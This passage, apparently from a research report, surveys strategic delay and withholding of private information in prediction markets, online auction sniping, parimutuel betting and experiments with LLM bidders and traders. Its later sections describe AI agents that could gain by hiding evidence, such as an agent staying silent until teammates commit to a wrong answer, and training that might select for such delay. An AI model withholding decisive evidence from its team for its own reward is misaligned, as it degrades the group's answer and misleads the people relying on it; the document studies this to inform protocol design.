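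Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium with such signals if at least one agent has more than one turn. The proof requires every signal to affect the answer's probability, whatever signals the other agents hold. The two-bit example does not meet this condition, since Alice's bit is irrelevant when Bob's is 0, but honesty is not an equilibrium there either, because Alice gains by bluffing. These results extend to more than two agents, because one can treat everyone who acts between two of Alice's turns as a single Bob.

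In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) show when agents with unconditionally independent signals reveal them. They assume a fixed order of turns that everyone knows and a somewhat stricter condition on how signals affect the forecast. In every equilibrium, an agent reveals nothing until all the agents that finish before it have taken their last turns.

If the order is A, B, C, A, B, C, B waits until turn five and C until turn six. A can reveal its signal on turn one or turn four, because B and C will stay silent in between. If agents could instead choose when to report within a fixed number of periods, Gao and colleagues expect all of them to pick the last period. The outcome would then depend on how the market handles simultaneous reports.

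Silence and bluffing need not make the final forecast less accurate. Every agent reports honestly on its last turn, so under Gao and colleagues' conditions the final forecast reflects everyone's signals. Delay does make earlier forecasts less accurate. In the two-bit example, the forecast after Bob's turn is always correct if Alice was honest at the start, but it is 50% half the time if she was silent. A user who reads the forecast at that point, or a program that ends the market one turn early, misses Alice's information.

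### Substitutes and complements in general

*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) explains these results with one principle that covers many other kinds of signals and scoring rules. It measures a signal's value by how much the signal raises the expected score of someone who uses it well. Signals are substitutes if each adds less value the more is already known about the others, and complements if each adds more. In the strongest form of the definition, this must hold even when an agent reveals only part of a signal or adds noise to it.

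If signals are strictly substitutes in this strong sense, agents reveal everything on their first turn in every equilibrium. If they are strictly complements in that sense, agents delay as long as possible in every equilibrium. Chen and Waggoner also prove a converse for each result. If signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of turns there is no equilibrium in which all agents reveal everything on their first turn. If they are not strong complements, then for some order there is no equilibrium in which all agents delay as long as possible.

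Everyday evidence can be of either kind. A barometer reading is less useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella if they have already seen a cloudy sky. The temperature and the dew point are more useful together, because rain is likely when the two are close.

Many signals combine information worth revealing early with information worth withholding. Chen and Waggoner describe a question with two parts, in which both agents know the answer to the first part and each holds half of what they need for the second. Each agent gains by announcing the first answer before the other does and keeping its half of the second until later. A single label such as "honest" or "strategic" would not describe this behavior well.

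For signals that are neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent, Gao and colleagues have only partial results. In the three-turn game, if Alice's signal has two possible values, then in equilibrium she reports honestly, stays silent, or sometimes makes the same report for both values so that Bob cannot tell them apart.

Whether signals are complements also depends on the scoring rule. *Structure and Design of Informational Substitutes* (Anunrojwong, 2018) shows that the only signals that are complements under every scoring rule are variants of "exclusive or", in which the event happens if exactly one of two bits is 1. Some conditionally independent signals with normally distributed errors are complements under many standard rules, even though conditional independence guarantees early honesty under the logarithmic rule in Chen and colleagues' model. Knowing how agents obtained their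 evidence is therefore not always enough to predict whether they will withhold it.

### Whether the group learns the answer in the end

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. For separable questions, which are a broad class, the forecast in every equilibrium approaches what the agents would believe if they pooled all their signals. This holds even if they delay and bluff, and whether or not their signals are independent in either sense.

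A question is separable if agents cannot settle on a shared forecast when their combined signals would show it to be wrong. Under any public belief that leaves the answer uncertain, at least one agent might have a signal that would lead it to change the forecast.

The two-bit example is separable. An agent that holds a 0 knows the event will not happen, so it disagrees with any forecast above zero. If nobody could be holding a 0, the event would be certain. Separability also holds for questions about the sum of the agents' signals, such as the total number of faults found when each agent has searched a different file.

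"Exclusive or" is not separable. If both bits are fair, the forecast starts at 50%. Alice still thinks the event is 50% likely after seeing her bit, and so does Bob after seeing his, so neither has a reason to change the forecast, although their two bits together determine the answer.

In his proof, Ostrovsky considers an outsider who sees every report but has no signal. As reports accumulate, the outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the answer was still uncertain, then by separability some agent could make a worthwhile profit by changing the forecast in any later round. An agent that never took this profit would not be maximising its payoff, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

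"In the end" means after an unlimited number of revisions, which Ostrovsky fits into a finite period by making the gaps between them ever shorter. The theorem does not give the forecast's accuracy after a fixed number of turns, such as three or nine. Ostrovsky also studies a different trading model with a finite number of rounds, in which the last price can be made as accurate as desired by adding rounds. With several strategic traders, this result requires an extra condition on the equilibrium.

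Chen and colleagues show that when the number of turns is unlimited, signals are unconditionally independent, and every signal always matters, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of reports. The forecast can keep getting closer to the truth while the agents delay full disclosure forever. One remedy the paper analyses is to make later payments smaller.

Other work shows that separability is a fragile guarantee of aggregation. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, note that a small change in what traders know can make a separable question non-separable. They find that markets aggregate information on nearly all questions if traders can buy extra signals cheaply enough in every period. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that aggregation can fail even on separable questions when some traders have imprecise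 beliefs and avoid bets with unclear odds. The starting price can then affect how much information the market aggregates. Their experiment supported both predictions.

### False consensus

Agents can get stuck even when they forecast honestly. Suppose a web page displays customers' text correctly only if exactly one of two modules converts special characters. Alice has read one module and Bob the other, and each module was equally likely to convert the characters or not. Both honestly report a 50% chance that the page works. They agree immediately and could repeat their forecasts forever, although telling each other what they had read would settle the question.

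Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus. Paying for better forecasts does not help, because neither agent can improve the forecast alone. Alice's finding provides no information by itself, but it provides one bit after Bob has disclosed his. The agents need to exchange evidence as well as probabilities.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that false consensus cannot occur when agents' signals are conditionally independent. If the information each of n agents still holds back is worth at most ε bits by itself, all of it together is worth at most nε bits. This bound holds whatever kind of messages the agents exchange. If they report their exact beliefs, they agree completely after one round.

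In an information cascade, agents with conditionally independent signals can still settle on a wrong answer. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agents agree only on the answer. The signals of those who copy would still change the probability of that answer, so the information they withhold has value.

### Which case AI teams resemble

*The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) distinguishes "generated" from "interpreted" signals, which helps in applying these results. Generated signals are noisy readings of the answer itself, like the two 80% readings. Interpreted signals come from looking at different features of a case, which together determine the answer. The paper reports an earlier finding by Hong and Page that interpreted yes-or-no signals are almost never conditionally independent.

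Several models that attempt the same question from the same material are closer to the first kind. Their errors are correlated, but this can make them closer substitutes. If two readings are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average among Kohli's nine judges, Alice still earns 0.28 bits by reporting first. She earns only 0.08 bits by waiting, because Bob's report is more likely to have already revealed her information to the market.

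Agents that each receive different documents are closer to having unconditionally independent signals. If the contents of one document don't help predict the contents of another, the signals are unconditionally independent, and a scored agent with several turns gains by holding back.

In the running example, Alice may do better by reporting at once or by waiting, depending on the setup. Suppose she and Bob both read the whole program, which contains a flaw half the time. Each finds an existing flaw 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If Alice has found a flaw, she earns one bit by immediately raising the forecast of "unsafe" from 50% to 100%. If she waits, there is a 60% chance that Bob also finds the flaw and she earns nothing. Otherwise he lowers the forecast to 29%, and she earns 1.81 bits by correcting it. Waiting therefore earns her 0.72 bits on average, less than the one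 bit she earns by reporting at once.

Now suppose Alice and Bob read one module each. Each module has a flaw half the time, independently of the other, and the program is unsafe if either module is flawed. The forecast that the program is unsafe starts at 75%. If Alice has found a flaw, reporting it at once earns her 0.42 bits. If she stays silent, Bob finds nothing half the time and lowers the forecast to 50%, and she then earns one bit by raising it to 100%. Staying silent earns her 0.50 bits on average, even though her discovery alone proves the program unsafe.

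Agents that search the web separately are likely to fall in between, since they will find some of the same pages and some different ones. Under a market scoring rule, such an agent may gain by quickly reporting what the others are also likely to find and holding back evidence that becomes more valuable after the others report.

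## Evidence from auctions and betting markets with deadlines

Theory predicts that agents with several turns will sometimes save their information for the last one. Online auctions and racetrack betting can show whether people do this when their own money is at stake, because both have closing times and records of when people bid or bet.

### Two ways to end an auction

Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran online auctions under almost the same rules. Both used proxy bidding, in which a bidder privately enters the most they will pay and the site bids for them, going only one small step above the next-highest bidder's limit. If one person enters $50, another enters $30 and the step is $1, the first person leads at $31. Other bidders can see the $31 but not the $50.

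Bidders in an online auction see the price move and can respond. Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, prove that under these conditions no strategy is best against every possible opponent. eBay told its customers to enter their true maximum once, early in the auction. That would be good advice if everyone submitted a single sealed bid, because the runner-up's limit sets the price and bidders would gain nothing by waiting.

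eBay auctions had a hard close, meaning they ended at a fixed time. Amazon auctions had a soft close, meaning that if anyone bid in the last ten minutes, the auction continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bidding just before the end, known as sniping, leaves rivals no time to reply under a hard close, but they always have time under a soft close.

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They collected 480 auctions, with 2,279 bidders, that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. Each site had 240 of the auctions, split evenly between computers and antiques. For Amazon, they measured the time of each bid against the deadline that would have applied if nobody had made that bid or any later one. The table shows how many auctions received a bid close to the deadline.

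| Time before the deadline | eBay auctions with a bid | Amazon auctions with a bid |
|---|---|---|
| Last hour | 68% | 23% |
| Last 10 minutes | 55% | 11% |
| Last minute | 37% | 0.4% |
| Last 10 seconds | 12% | 0% |

Roth and Ockenfels estimated bidders' experience from the number of ratings they had received from trading partners. Experienced bidders were more likely than beginners to bid in the last ten minutes on eBay and less likely to do so on Amazon, though the Amazon result was only weakly significant. We would expect this pattern if bidders gradually learned which timing worked better under each site's rule.

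Habits such as procrastination, and search pages that put the auctions ending soonest at the top, should produce about as much late bidding on one site as on the other. These causes probably explain some of the late bids on Amazon, but they can't explain the gap between the sites.

Because this was a natural experiment, other differences between the sites could have affected the result. eBay listed about ten times as many computers as Amazon, and buyers and sellers chose which site to use. People who like to bid late may have preferred eBay, though that would not easily explain why experience had opposite effects on bidders at the two sites.

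### Changing only the ending rule

To remove these doubts, Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, ran laboratory auctions. Two people at a time bid for an imaginary item. Each had a private value for it, drawn at random between $6 and $10, and the winner received that value in cash minus the price. Bidding continued in rounds until a round passed without a bid, and then each person had one last chance to bid.

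The experiment compared three versions of this last chance. In the soft-close version, a last bid had an 80% chance of reaching the auction, and if it did, bidding reopened. In the two hard-close versions, the auction ended after the last bids, which had an 80% chance of arriving in one version and always arrived in the other. Each version had 48 participants, who bid in a series of auctions with changing partners.

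| | Soft close | Hard close, 80% of last bids arrive | Hard close, all last bids arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders making a last bid, first auction | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Bidders making a last bid, 18th auction | about 10% | about 50% | about 80% |
| Price before the last chance, as a share of the final price (experienced bidders) | over 90% | about 70% | under 50% |

Participants in different versions behaved alike at first but diverged as they gained experience, as the field data had suggested. Because the experimenters assigned people to versions at random, the ending rule alone must have caused the difference.

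The last row of the table matters most for pooled judgments. Under a soft close, the price before the last chance to bid was a good guide to the final price. Under a hard close with certain delivery, the price at that point was less than half its final level, because people had saved their serious bids for the end. In Gao and colleagues' theory of forecasting markets, agents that wait for their last turn similarly leave the earlier forecasts uninformative.

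### Why people snipe

Bidders may snipe for several reasons, most of which have nothing to do with information. Roth and Ockenfels sent questionnaires to 368 people who had made last-minute bids on eBay, and a fifth replied. Of these, 91% said they usually planned to bid late. Most explained that they wanted to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. They also knew that a late bid might not arrive in time. 86% had at least once started a bid that arrived after the auction closed, and the median estimate was that this happened 10% of the time.

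The risk that a last-second bid won't arrive can make sniping profitable, through a kind of tacit collusion against the seller. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 21, the minimum bid is 1, and a last-second bid arrives with probability 0.9. If both bid 21 early, the price rises to 21 and neither gains anything.

Now suppose both wait until the last second and then enter 21. Both bids arrive 81% of the time, in which case the price is again 21. But with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the first bidder's bid arrives and the second's does not. The first bidder then pays only the minimum of 1 and gains 20. Each bidder therefore expects to earn 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, while the seller's expected revenue falls from 21 to about 17.2.

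These numbers fit the model of Ockenfels and Roth, in which each sniper's expected profit is p(1 − p)(H − m), where p is the chance that a late bid arrives, H the value of the item and m the minimum bid. Neither bidder gains by bidding early, because the other then has time to enter 21 as well, and the profit disappears. The threat to retaliate is credible because entering one's full value is sensible once a bidding war has begun.

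Under a soft close, bidders can't avoid a bidding war by waiting to bid late, because a late bid that arrives extends the auction. A late bid may also still get lost. Ockenfels and Roth prove that no bidder bids at the last moment in equilibrium when all bidders value the item equally and would rather win at zero profit than lose.

Tacit collusion works only if some bids fail to arrive. In the example, the expected profit is 3.2 if late bids arrive 80% of the time and zero if they always arrive. If collusion were the main reason for sniping, Ariely and colleagues should have seen less sniping when delivery was certain. They saw more, which suggests that bidders sniped mainly for another reason.

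Many bidders do not follow eBay's advice. They start low and raise their bid each time somebody outbids them, perhaps because they think they are in an ordinary auction where the winner pays their own bid. Sniping works well against such bidders. Suppose a naive bidder values the item at 30, starts by bidding 1 and will raise the bid if outbid. A rival who values the item at 21 can't win by bidding early. But if the bid increment is 1 and a last-second bid has a 90% chance of arriving in time, the rival has a 90% chance of winning at a price of 2, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 19 = 17.1. If the bid were certain to arrive, the gain would be 19, so this motive for sniping becomes stronger as late bids become more reliable, as happened in the laboratory.

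Later eBay records, from October 2000, support this explanation. Of 1,339 bidders, 38% bid more than once in the same auction, and they had less experience on average than those who bid once. They also tended to bid more often when others in the auction were doing the same. In the laboratory auctions with a hard close, people who made more early bids earned less.

Agents that judge whether code is safe have no price to keep down, so neither of these motives applies to them, but a third motive does.

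### Experts who hide what they know

In some auctions, a bid reveals information. Suppose a dealer can tell genuine antiques from fakes and would pay 15 for a genuine piece. An amateur would pay 21 for a genuine piece but can't tell the difference. Nine pieces in ten are fakes, worth nothing to either of them. The minimum bid and the bidding step are both 1.

An amateur who bids 21 on every piece loses money on average, because the small, frequent losses on fakes outweigh the occasional gain. The amateur therefore stays out unless something shows that a piece is genuine. An early bid from the dealer shows this, and the amateur then outbids the dealer, who gets nothing. If the dealer waits until the last second, the amateur learns too late to outbid the dealer. If a last-second bid has a 90% chance of arriving, the dealer expects to earn 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 on each genuine piece.

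This example follows a model by Ockenfels and Roth. It resembles the case of the two code modules, in which Alice earned more by letting Bob act before she revealed a flaw. The dealer has evidence that would settle the question for everyone, but loses that advantage by disclosing it while others can still act.

About a tenth of the people who answered Roth and Ockenfels's survey, mostly experienced antiques bidders, said they bid late to avoid revealing their judgment of an item to other bidders. One warned that if you are a known expert and bid early, "you have authenticated the item for free and invite bidding by others".

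Comparing antiques with computers gives a broader test. Most of the computers were new and had a public retail price, whereas judging the value of an antique often takes an expert. If experts snipe to hide what they know, antiques should attract more late bids than computers, but only under a hard close. On eBay, 59% of antiques auctions and 40% of computer auctions drew a bid in the last five minutes. On Amazon, the figure was about 3% for both. In an earlier sample of about 1,000 eBay auctions, the largest share of last-minute bids, 56%, was in a category for antiques from the ancient world.

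This evidence is weaker than the evidence on ending rules. In the October 2000 data, Ockenfels and Roth found no significant difference between antiques and computers. They suggest that eBay's new section for auction houses and dealers may have drawn the experts away. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The laboratory experiment can't settle the matter, because its participants knew their own values exactly and had nothing to learn from each other's bids.

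A soft close prevents experts from hiding information, but also from profiting by it. In Ockenfels and Roth's model, the dealer never wins an auction with a soft close, because the amateur always has time to respond. A dealer who expects this has no reason to bid or to work at telling genuine pieces from fakes. A rule that makes secrecy useless can therefore leave the group with less information if gathering it takes effort and the only reward comes from using it before others do.

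### Pooled betting

Most racetracks use pooled betting, also called parimutuel betting. All the money goes into one pool, the track takes a cut, and those who backed the winner share the rest in proportion to their bets. If t is the track's cut, each unit bet on the winning horse pays

(1 − t) × total pool / money on that horse.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 has 600 on horse A and 400 on horse B, and the track takes no cut. A bet on A pays 1.67 per unit if A wins, and a bet on B pays 2.50 if B wins. A bet on A breaks even on average if A wins 60% of the time, which is also A's share of the money. If people keep betting until no horse is a better bet than another, each horse's share of the money will equal its chance of winning. These shares then serve as a group forecast, much like the price in a prediction market.

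A public board shows provisional odds as bets come in. Everyone who backs the same horse receives the same final odds, whether they bet an hour or a second before the close, and bettors normally can't withdraw a bet.

Racetrack bettors place a large share of their money near the end of the betting period. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) cite data in *The Timing of Parimutuel Bets*, collected by the economist Colin Camerer, in which about half the money came in during the last three minutes. Hanyu, Ishii and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* that bettors on Japanese races had placed only about a quarter of the money by 20 minutes before the start, and placed nearly half in the last five minutes. Because a good deal of money also comes in earlier, a theory of timing has to explain both early and late betting.

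### Why some bettors wait and others hurry

Ottaviani and Sørensen attribute late betting to private information. In their model, a very large number of small bettors each have a private signal about which of two horses will win, and no single bet is big enough to change the odds. If they all bet on their signals early, the odds would reveal their combined information, and a bettor who had waited could use it to pick the likelier winner. Each bettor would therefore prefer to wait.

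In equilibrium, no early bet by these bettors carries any information. Waiting until the last moment is an equilibrium for all of them, and it is the only one when the two horses are in symmetrical positions. Smaller groups have a further reason to wait, because others may copy an early bet and lower its return. Suppose the pool has 500 on each horse, the track takes nothing, and one bettor has private information that A is 70% likely to win. A bet of 1 on A returns 0.7 × 2 = 1.40 on average. If others guess why the bettor chose A and bet another 200 on it, the expected return drops to 1.20.

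The signals in this model are noisy, independent observations of the same answer, like the two 80% readings that made early honest reporting profitable under a market scoring rule. In a betting pool, however, early and late bets on the same horse pay the same, so there is no reward for being first. Whether agents reveal their signals early therefore depends not only on whether the signals are substitutes, but also on whether the payment rewards revealing them first.

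Bettors have the opposite incentive if they are large and share the same information. Suppose two professionals both know that horse A has an 80% chance of winning, while the public has bet 100 on each of the two horses and the track takes nothing. Backing A is profitable, but every extra unit bet on A lowers the payout for both professionals. If they bet at the same time, each does best to bet about 87 and expects a profit of 8.0.

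If one of them goes first, that bettor bets about 115. This makes the odds on A less attractive, so the other bets only about 78. The leader expects a profit of 8.4 and the follower 5.7. Neither wants to be the follower, and since they know the same things, neither has private information to hide. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in a game of this kind, where each bettor chooses one moment to bet, either all the bettors or all but one bet at the first opportunity.

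These results suggest that people bet early on what everyone knows and wait until the end to bet on what only they know. Chen and Waggoner's two-part question had a similar solution under a scoring rule. But Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze the two motives separately and do not work out what a bettor with both kinds of information would do.

### What late bets do to the final odds

When many people bet at the last moment, nobody can react to what the others' bets reveal. *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2008) shows that this distorts the final odds in a predictable direction.

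Suppose two horses race and the fitter one wins 90% of the time. Thousands of bettors each have a signal about which horse is fitter. Each signal is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and everyone bets one unit on the horse their signal favours. About 70% of the money then goes on the fitter horse. Anyone who sees this split can be almost certain which horse is fitter, because the other horse would practically never attract 70% of the money. The betting shares therefore imply a 70% chance for the favourite, whose true chance is 90%, and a 30% chance for the other horse, whose true chance is 10%.

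If the track took no cut, a unit bet on the favourite would return 1.29 on average, and a unit bet on the outsider only 0.33. Researchers have observed this pattern at racetracks since 1949 and call it the favourite-longshot bias, a longshot being a horse that is unlikely to win. The bettors in this example would move money to the favourite until the bias disappeared if they could revise their bets after seeing the final split, but betting has closed by then.

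Each bettor in the example makes the best bet given what they can see. Someone whose signal favours A knows that others have signals too but can't see them, so they back A. The group's bets contain enough information to justify a forecast of 90%, but the pool produces a forecast of 70%.

The favorite-longshot bias can reverse in small groups. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), in *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, link its direction to the ratio of private information to noise in the market, which depends partly on the number of bettors. Suppose three people bet equal amounts on a two-horse race, and each has a private signal that is right 55% of the time. If two bet on A and one on B, A has 67% of the money but only a 55% chance of winning. If all three bet on A, it has all the money but only a 65% chance. A team of three AI agents is closer to this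 case than to a crowd at a racetrack, so the share of agents that favour an answer could overstate its probability.

### Twenty years of Japanese racing

Other explanations of the favourite-longshot bias, such as that people may enjoy risk or overestimate small chances, don't involve timing. Separating these from the effect of late information requires data on how the odds moved as well as where they ended. Hanyu and colleagues used odds recorded every five minutes for Japan Racing Association races from 2004 to 2023, covering 894,127 starts by individual horses.

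The association keeps 20% of the pool, so if the odds reflected the horses' true chances, a 100-yen bet on any horse would return 80 yen on average. Hanyu and colleagues found that average returns fell as the odds lengthened. On their fitted line, a 100-yen bet returned an average of about 83 yen on horses that paid 2 yen per yen bet if they won, and about 67 yen on horses that paid 100.

They then compared horses that had the same final odds but whose odds had changed differently during betting. Horses that became more popular in the last five minutes did better, which would not happen if final odds contained all the information in the bets. A horse whose odds had shortened by 10% in that time returned about 3.6 yen more per 100 yen bet than one whose odds had not moved. Changes in earlier five-minute periods had no consistent relation to returns.

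When Hanyu and colleagues accounted for late movements, the relation between final odds and returns weakened by a quarter. Late information therefore seems to explain part of the bias, and the rest may have other causes, such as a taste for risk. Nobody could have made money from the pattern, because the last movement becomes visible only after betting has closed.

The study also tested other predictions of the information theory. Wet and damaged tracks make races harder to predict, which should make private information less useful and the bias smaller, and the bias was smaller on those tracks. It was also smaller for bets on which two horses would finish first and second, where the money is spread over many more possible outcomes. The theory also predicts a larger bias when more people bet, but Hanyu and colleagues found no sign of that. They suggest that big races attract casual bettors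 who add little information.

The timing of the bets is consistent with strategic delay but does not prove it. The records do not identify who placed each bet, so they can't show that well-informed people deliberately waited. News that reached everybody just before the start would also make late bets more accurate. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that public news alone would not produce the favourite-longshot bias, but late movements explain only part of that bias, so news could still play some role.

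### From bidders and bettors to teams of agents

Late bidding did little harm to the outcome of the laboratory auctions when every bid arrived. In the second half of the experiment, the bidder who valued the item more still won 98% of the time under a hard close with certain delivery. Each bidder already knew what the item was worth to them, so the auction only had to find the highest bid. A betting pool has to combine what different people know, which is harder, and late betting leaves information unused. A team of agents judging a piece of code also has to combine what its members know.

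The agents may have quite different incentives, though. Bidders want a low price and bettors want good odds, and both gain when others lack their information. An agent on a team may only want the right answer. In the running example, suppose B has found the flaw and can choose when to speak. A and C will say "safe" unless they hear from B first, and answers are final.

If the team earns a reward only when its majority is right, B should speak first, because A and C will then change their answers. If each agent earns 1 for being right itself, B earns 1 no matter when it speaks, so it has no reason to hurry or wait. But if the agents who are right split a prize of 3, B earns 1 by speaking first and 3 by waiting until A and C have committed to "safe", which leaves the majority wrong. The split prize works like a betting pool, and a developer could create one without realizing it, for instance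 by ranking agents against each other and rewarding the best.

Agents could respond to such an incentive without understanding it. In *Internet Auctions with Artificial Adaptive Agents*, Duffy and Ünver (2007) simulated bidding programs that followed simple rules. A genetic algorithm, which favours and recombines the strategies that earn most, updated those rules over repeated auctions. They used the simulations to explain why late bidding is common under a hard close but not under a soft one. Training that rewards language models for their payoffs could in principle select for delay in the same way, if the models can choose when to commit.

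A debate with a fixed final round resembles an auction with a hard close, because nobody can respond to what an agent discloses in that round. Messages between agents also usually arrive, as late bids did in the version of the laboratory auction with the most sniping. But participants in that version sniped mainly because it kept the price down, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often agents with a different reward would wait.

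If every agent waits until the last moment, a sequential protocol turns into a simultaneous one. This can be harmless, because copying makes larger groups less accurate when their members have independent hunches. It does harm when one agent has evidence that would change the others' minds, as B does, and discloses it only after they have voted.

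## Experiments with AI agents that have payoffs

People who bid with their own money often wait until it is too late for others to respond. AI agents have no money of their own, but researchers can prompt them to maximise profit or reward them for it in training. A few experiments have given agents such a goal and an opportunity to gain by holding back.

### Last-minute bidding by GPT-4o

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) recreated eBay's auctions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each auction, three copies of the model bid for an item over ten periods, which the prompt called days. Each copy had a private value for the item, drawn at random between $0 and $99, and was told to maximise its profit. In every period it could raise its maximum bid or leave it unchanged. The copies took turns in the first nine periods,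 so each could respond to the others, but decided simultaneously in the tenth.

Thirty auctions had a hard close and thirty had a soft close, under which a late bid that changed the leader added another period. Shah and colleagues found that the eventual winner last raised its maximum in the tenth period in 19 of the 30 hard-close auctions and in 2 of the 30 soft-close ones. The median period for this last raise was the tenth under the hard close and between the fifth and sixth under the soft close. GPT-4o therefore responded to the ending rule in the same direction as people bidding on eBay and Amazon.

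Thirty auctions per rule are enough to establish the direction of the effect but not its size. The 95% confidence interval for the share of late winning bids runs from about 46% to 78% under the hard close and from 2% to 21% under the soft close. The measure would also count a bidder as late whether it stayed out for nine periods or raised its bid a little in every period, though only the first was delaying. Gradual bidding alone can't explain the gap between the rules, because GPT-4o could bid gradually under either one.

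GPT-4o may have been imitating what people have written about eBay. The prompt included the words "This is an eBay auction", and eBay is well known for last-minute bidding. The name alone can't explain the result, because both versions used the eBay prompt and differed only in the closing rule. But the model could also have learned from published comparisons of the two rules that last-minute bidding doesn't work when a late bid extends the auction.

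Comparing GPT-4o with human beginners makes this more plausible. In the laboratory auctions of Ariely and colleagues, people bid late about equally often under every ending rule until they gained experience. GPT-4o had no earlier auctions to learn from, yet its behavior already differed sharply between the rules. Either it worked out the consequences of each rule from the prompt, or it drew on text by and about experienced bidders. Running the auction without the word "eBay", and with an unfamiliar ending rule, would help distinguish these explanations.

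Shah and colleagues tested five models in simpler auctions but only GPT-4o in the eBay format, so other models might behave differently there. In one of the simpler auctions, each bidder submitted one sealed bid and the winner paid the second-highest bid, which made bidding one's true value the best strategy. GPT-4o bid within 2% of its true value 31% of the time, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, did so 99% of the time. In the eBay format, a model that bids this accurately might enter its full value on the first day, or it might snipe more skilfully.

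As in the laboratory auctions with people, the bidders had nothing to learn from each other. The experiment shows that a prompted model can adapt its timing to a deadline, but it does not show whether the model would hide evidence from a group.

### A market with three AI traders

Galanis's prediction markets more closely resemble a team that pools evidence. The traders had to judge whether an imaginary company's profits would exceed one million, which depended on sales in three countries, A, B and C, each equally likely to be a "yes" or a "no". The traders' private signals, taken together, always determined the answer. Each trader began with £1,000, and the logarithmic market scoring rule determined its profit or loss.

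The markets had four levels of difficulty. The last column of the table shows where the price would go if the traders each moved it in turn to their honest belief.

| Level | Each trader knows | Profits exceed one million if | Actual results (A, B, C) | Honest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 75%, 100%, 100% |
| Medium | One country | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, no | 25%, 50%, 0% |
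| Hard | One country | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| Very Hard | Two countries | Exactly two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 50%, 50%, 0% |

In a Hard market, trader 1 knows that A is a "yes" and sets the price at 25%, the chance that B and C are also "yes". Trader 1 would have set the price at zero if A were a "no", so trader 2 can infer trader 1's signal and raise the price to 50%. Trader 3 can then infer both signals and raise it to 100%.

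The Very Hard market requires a longer chain of reasoning. Trader 1 sees that B and C are both "yes", so the answer depends on A and the price should be 50%. If B and C had both been "no", trader 1 would have set the price at zero, so everyone learns that at least one of them is a "yes". Trader 2, who sees A and C, also believes 50% and leaves the price unchanged. If C had been a "no", trader 2 would have known that B was a "yes" and could have worked out the answer. Its inaction therefore reveals that C is a "yes". Trader 3 knows that A and B are "yes", so it can conclude that all three are "yes" and the price should be zero.

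All four questions are separable, so by Ostrovsky's theorem rational traders should eventually reach the right answer whether they report honestly or strategically.

Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, with a starting price of 30%, 50% or 70%. In half of them, traders could post public comments. On every turn, each trader also wrote a note that only it would see later. Some prompts told traders to consider only the current round, and others told them to consider all their rounds, including how a trade would affect other traders' beliefs. Galanis ran every combination in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. There were 1,772 markets in total, including a few accidental repeats.

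Traders could earn more by holding back in the longer markets. In a Hard market where traders 2 and 3 report honestly on their first turns, trader 1 earns about £10 on average from its signal if it does the same. It could instead move the price to 12.5%, the probability anyone would give without a private signal, and save its signal for its next turn. The signal would then earn it about £17, provided the others realised that 12.5% revealed nothing.

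### How accurate the markets were

The median January market put a 91% probability on the correct answer. The next table breaks this down by difficulty and adds the results of 576 later markets, which Galanis ran in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A market counts as right if its final price was within 10 percentage points of the truth, and as confidently wrong if it was more than 90 points away.

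| Level | Median probability of the correct answer, January | Right, January | Right, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 100% | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | Almost 100% | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 73% | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very Hard | 50% | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The final price can be wrong even when no one has withheld evidence, because traders may misread an honest trade or make a bad one. Galanis reproduces a private note from an Easy market in which trader 1 correctly calculated a 75% chance. It then planned to buy enough shares to push the price from 50% to 99.5%, which it described as still below its belief. At its own estimate of 75%, this trade would lose about £65 on average, while moving the price to 75% would gain £13. Other traders could have mistaken the purchase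 for a bluff, but the note shows that it was a reasoning error.

Such mistakes were expensive, and traders lost £46 on average. A trader that always chose "hold" would have done better than average. Only the third trader made a profit on average, about £20, while the first lost about £58 and the second about £100. Acting last was therefore an advantage, but the order was fixed, so the other traders could not wait to act last.

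Neither public comments nor extra rounds had a significant effect on accuracy. Comments could have helped most in the Very Hard markets. If trader 1 had stated that B and C were "yes", trader 2 would have known the answer at once. Galanis estimated the effect of comments across all four levels combined, so a benefit limited to one level would be harder to detect.

### What the traders disclosed

Galanis first measured withholding by comparing the length of each public comment with that of the private note from the same turn. Notes averaged 83.5 words and comments 40, and the note was longer 94% of the time. Galanis calls this gap information hoarding, but length is a poor measure of hoarding. A note that justifies a trade will usually be longer than a comment, and a short comment can still state the signal. A second measure, the word overlap between the two texts, has the same weakness.

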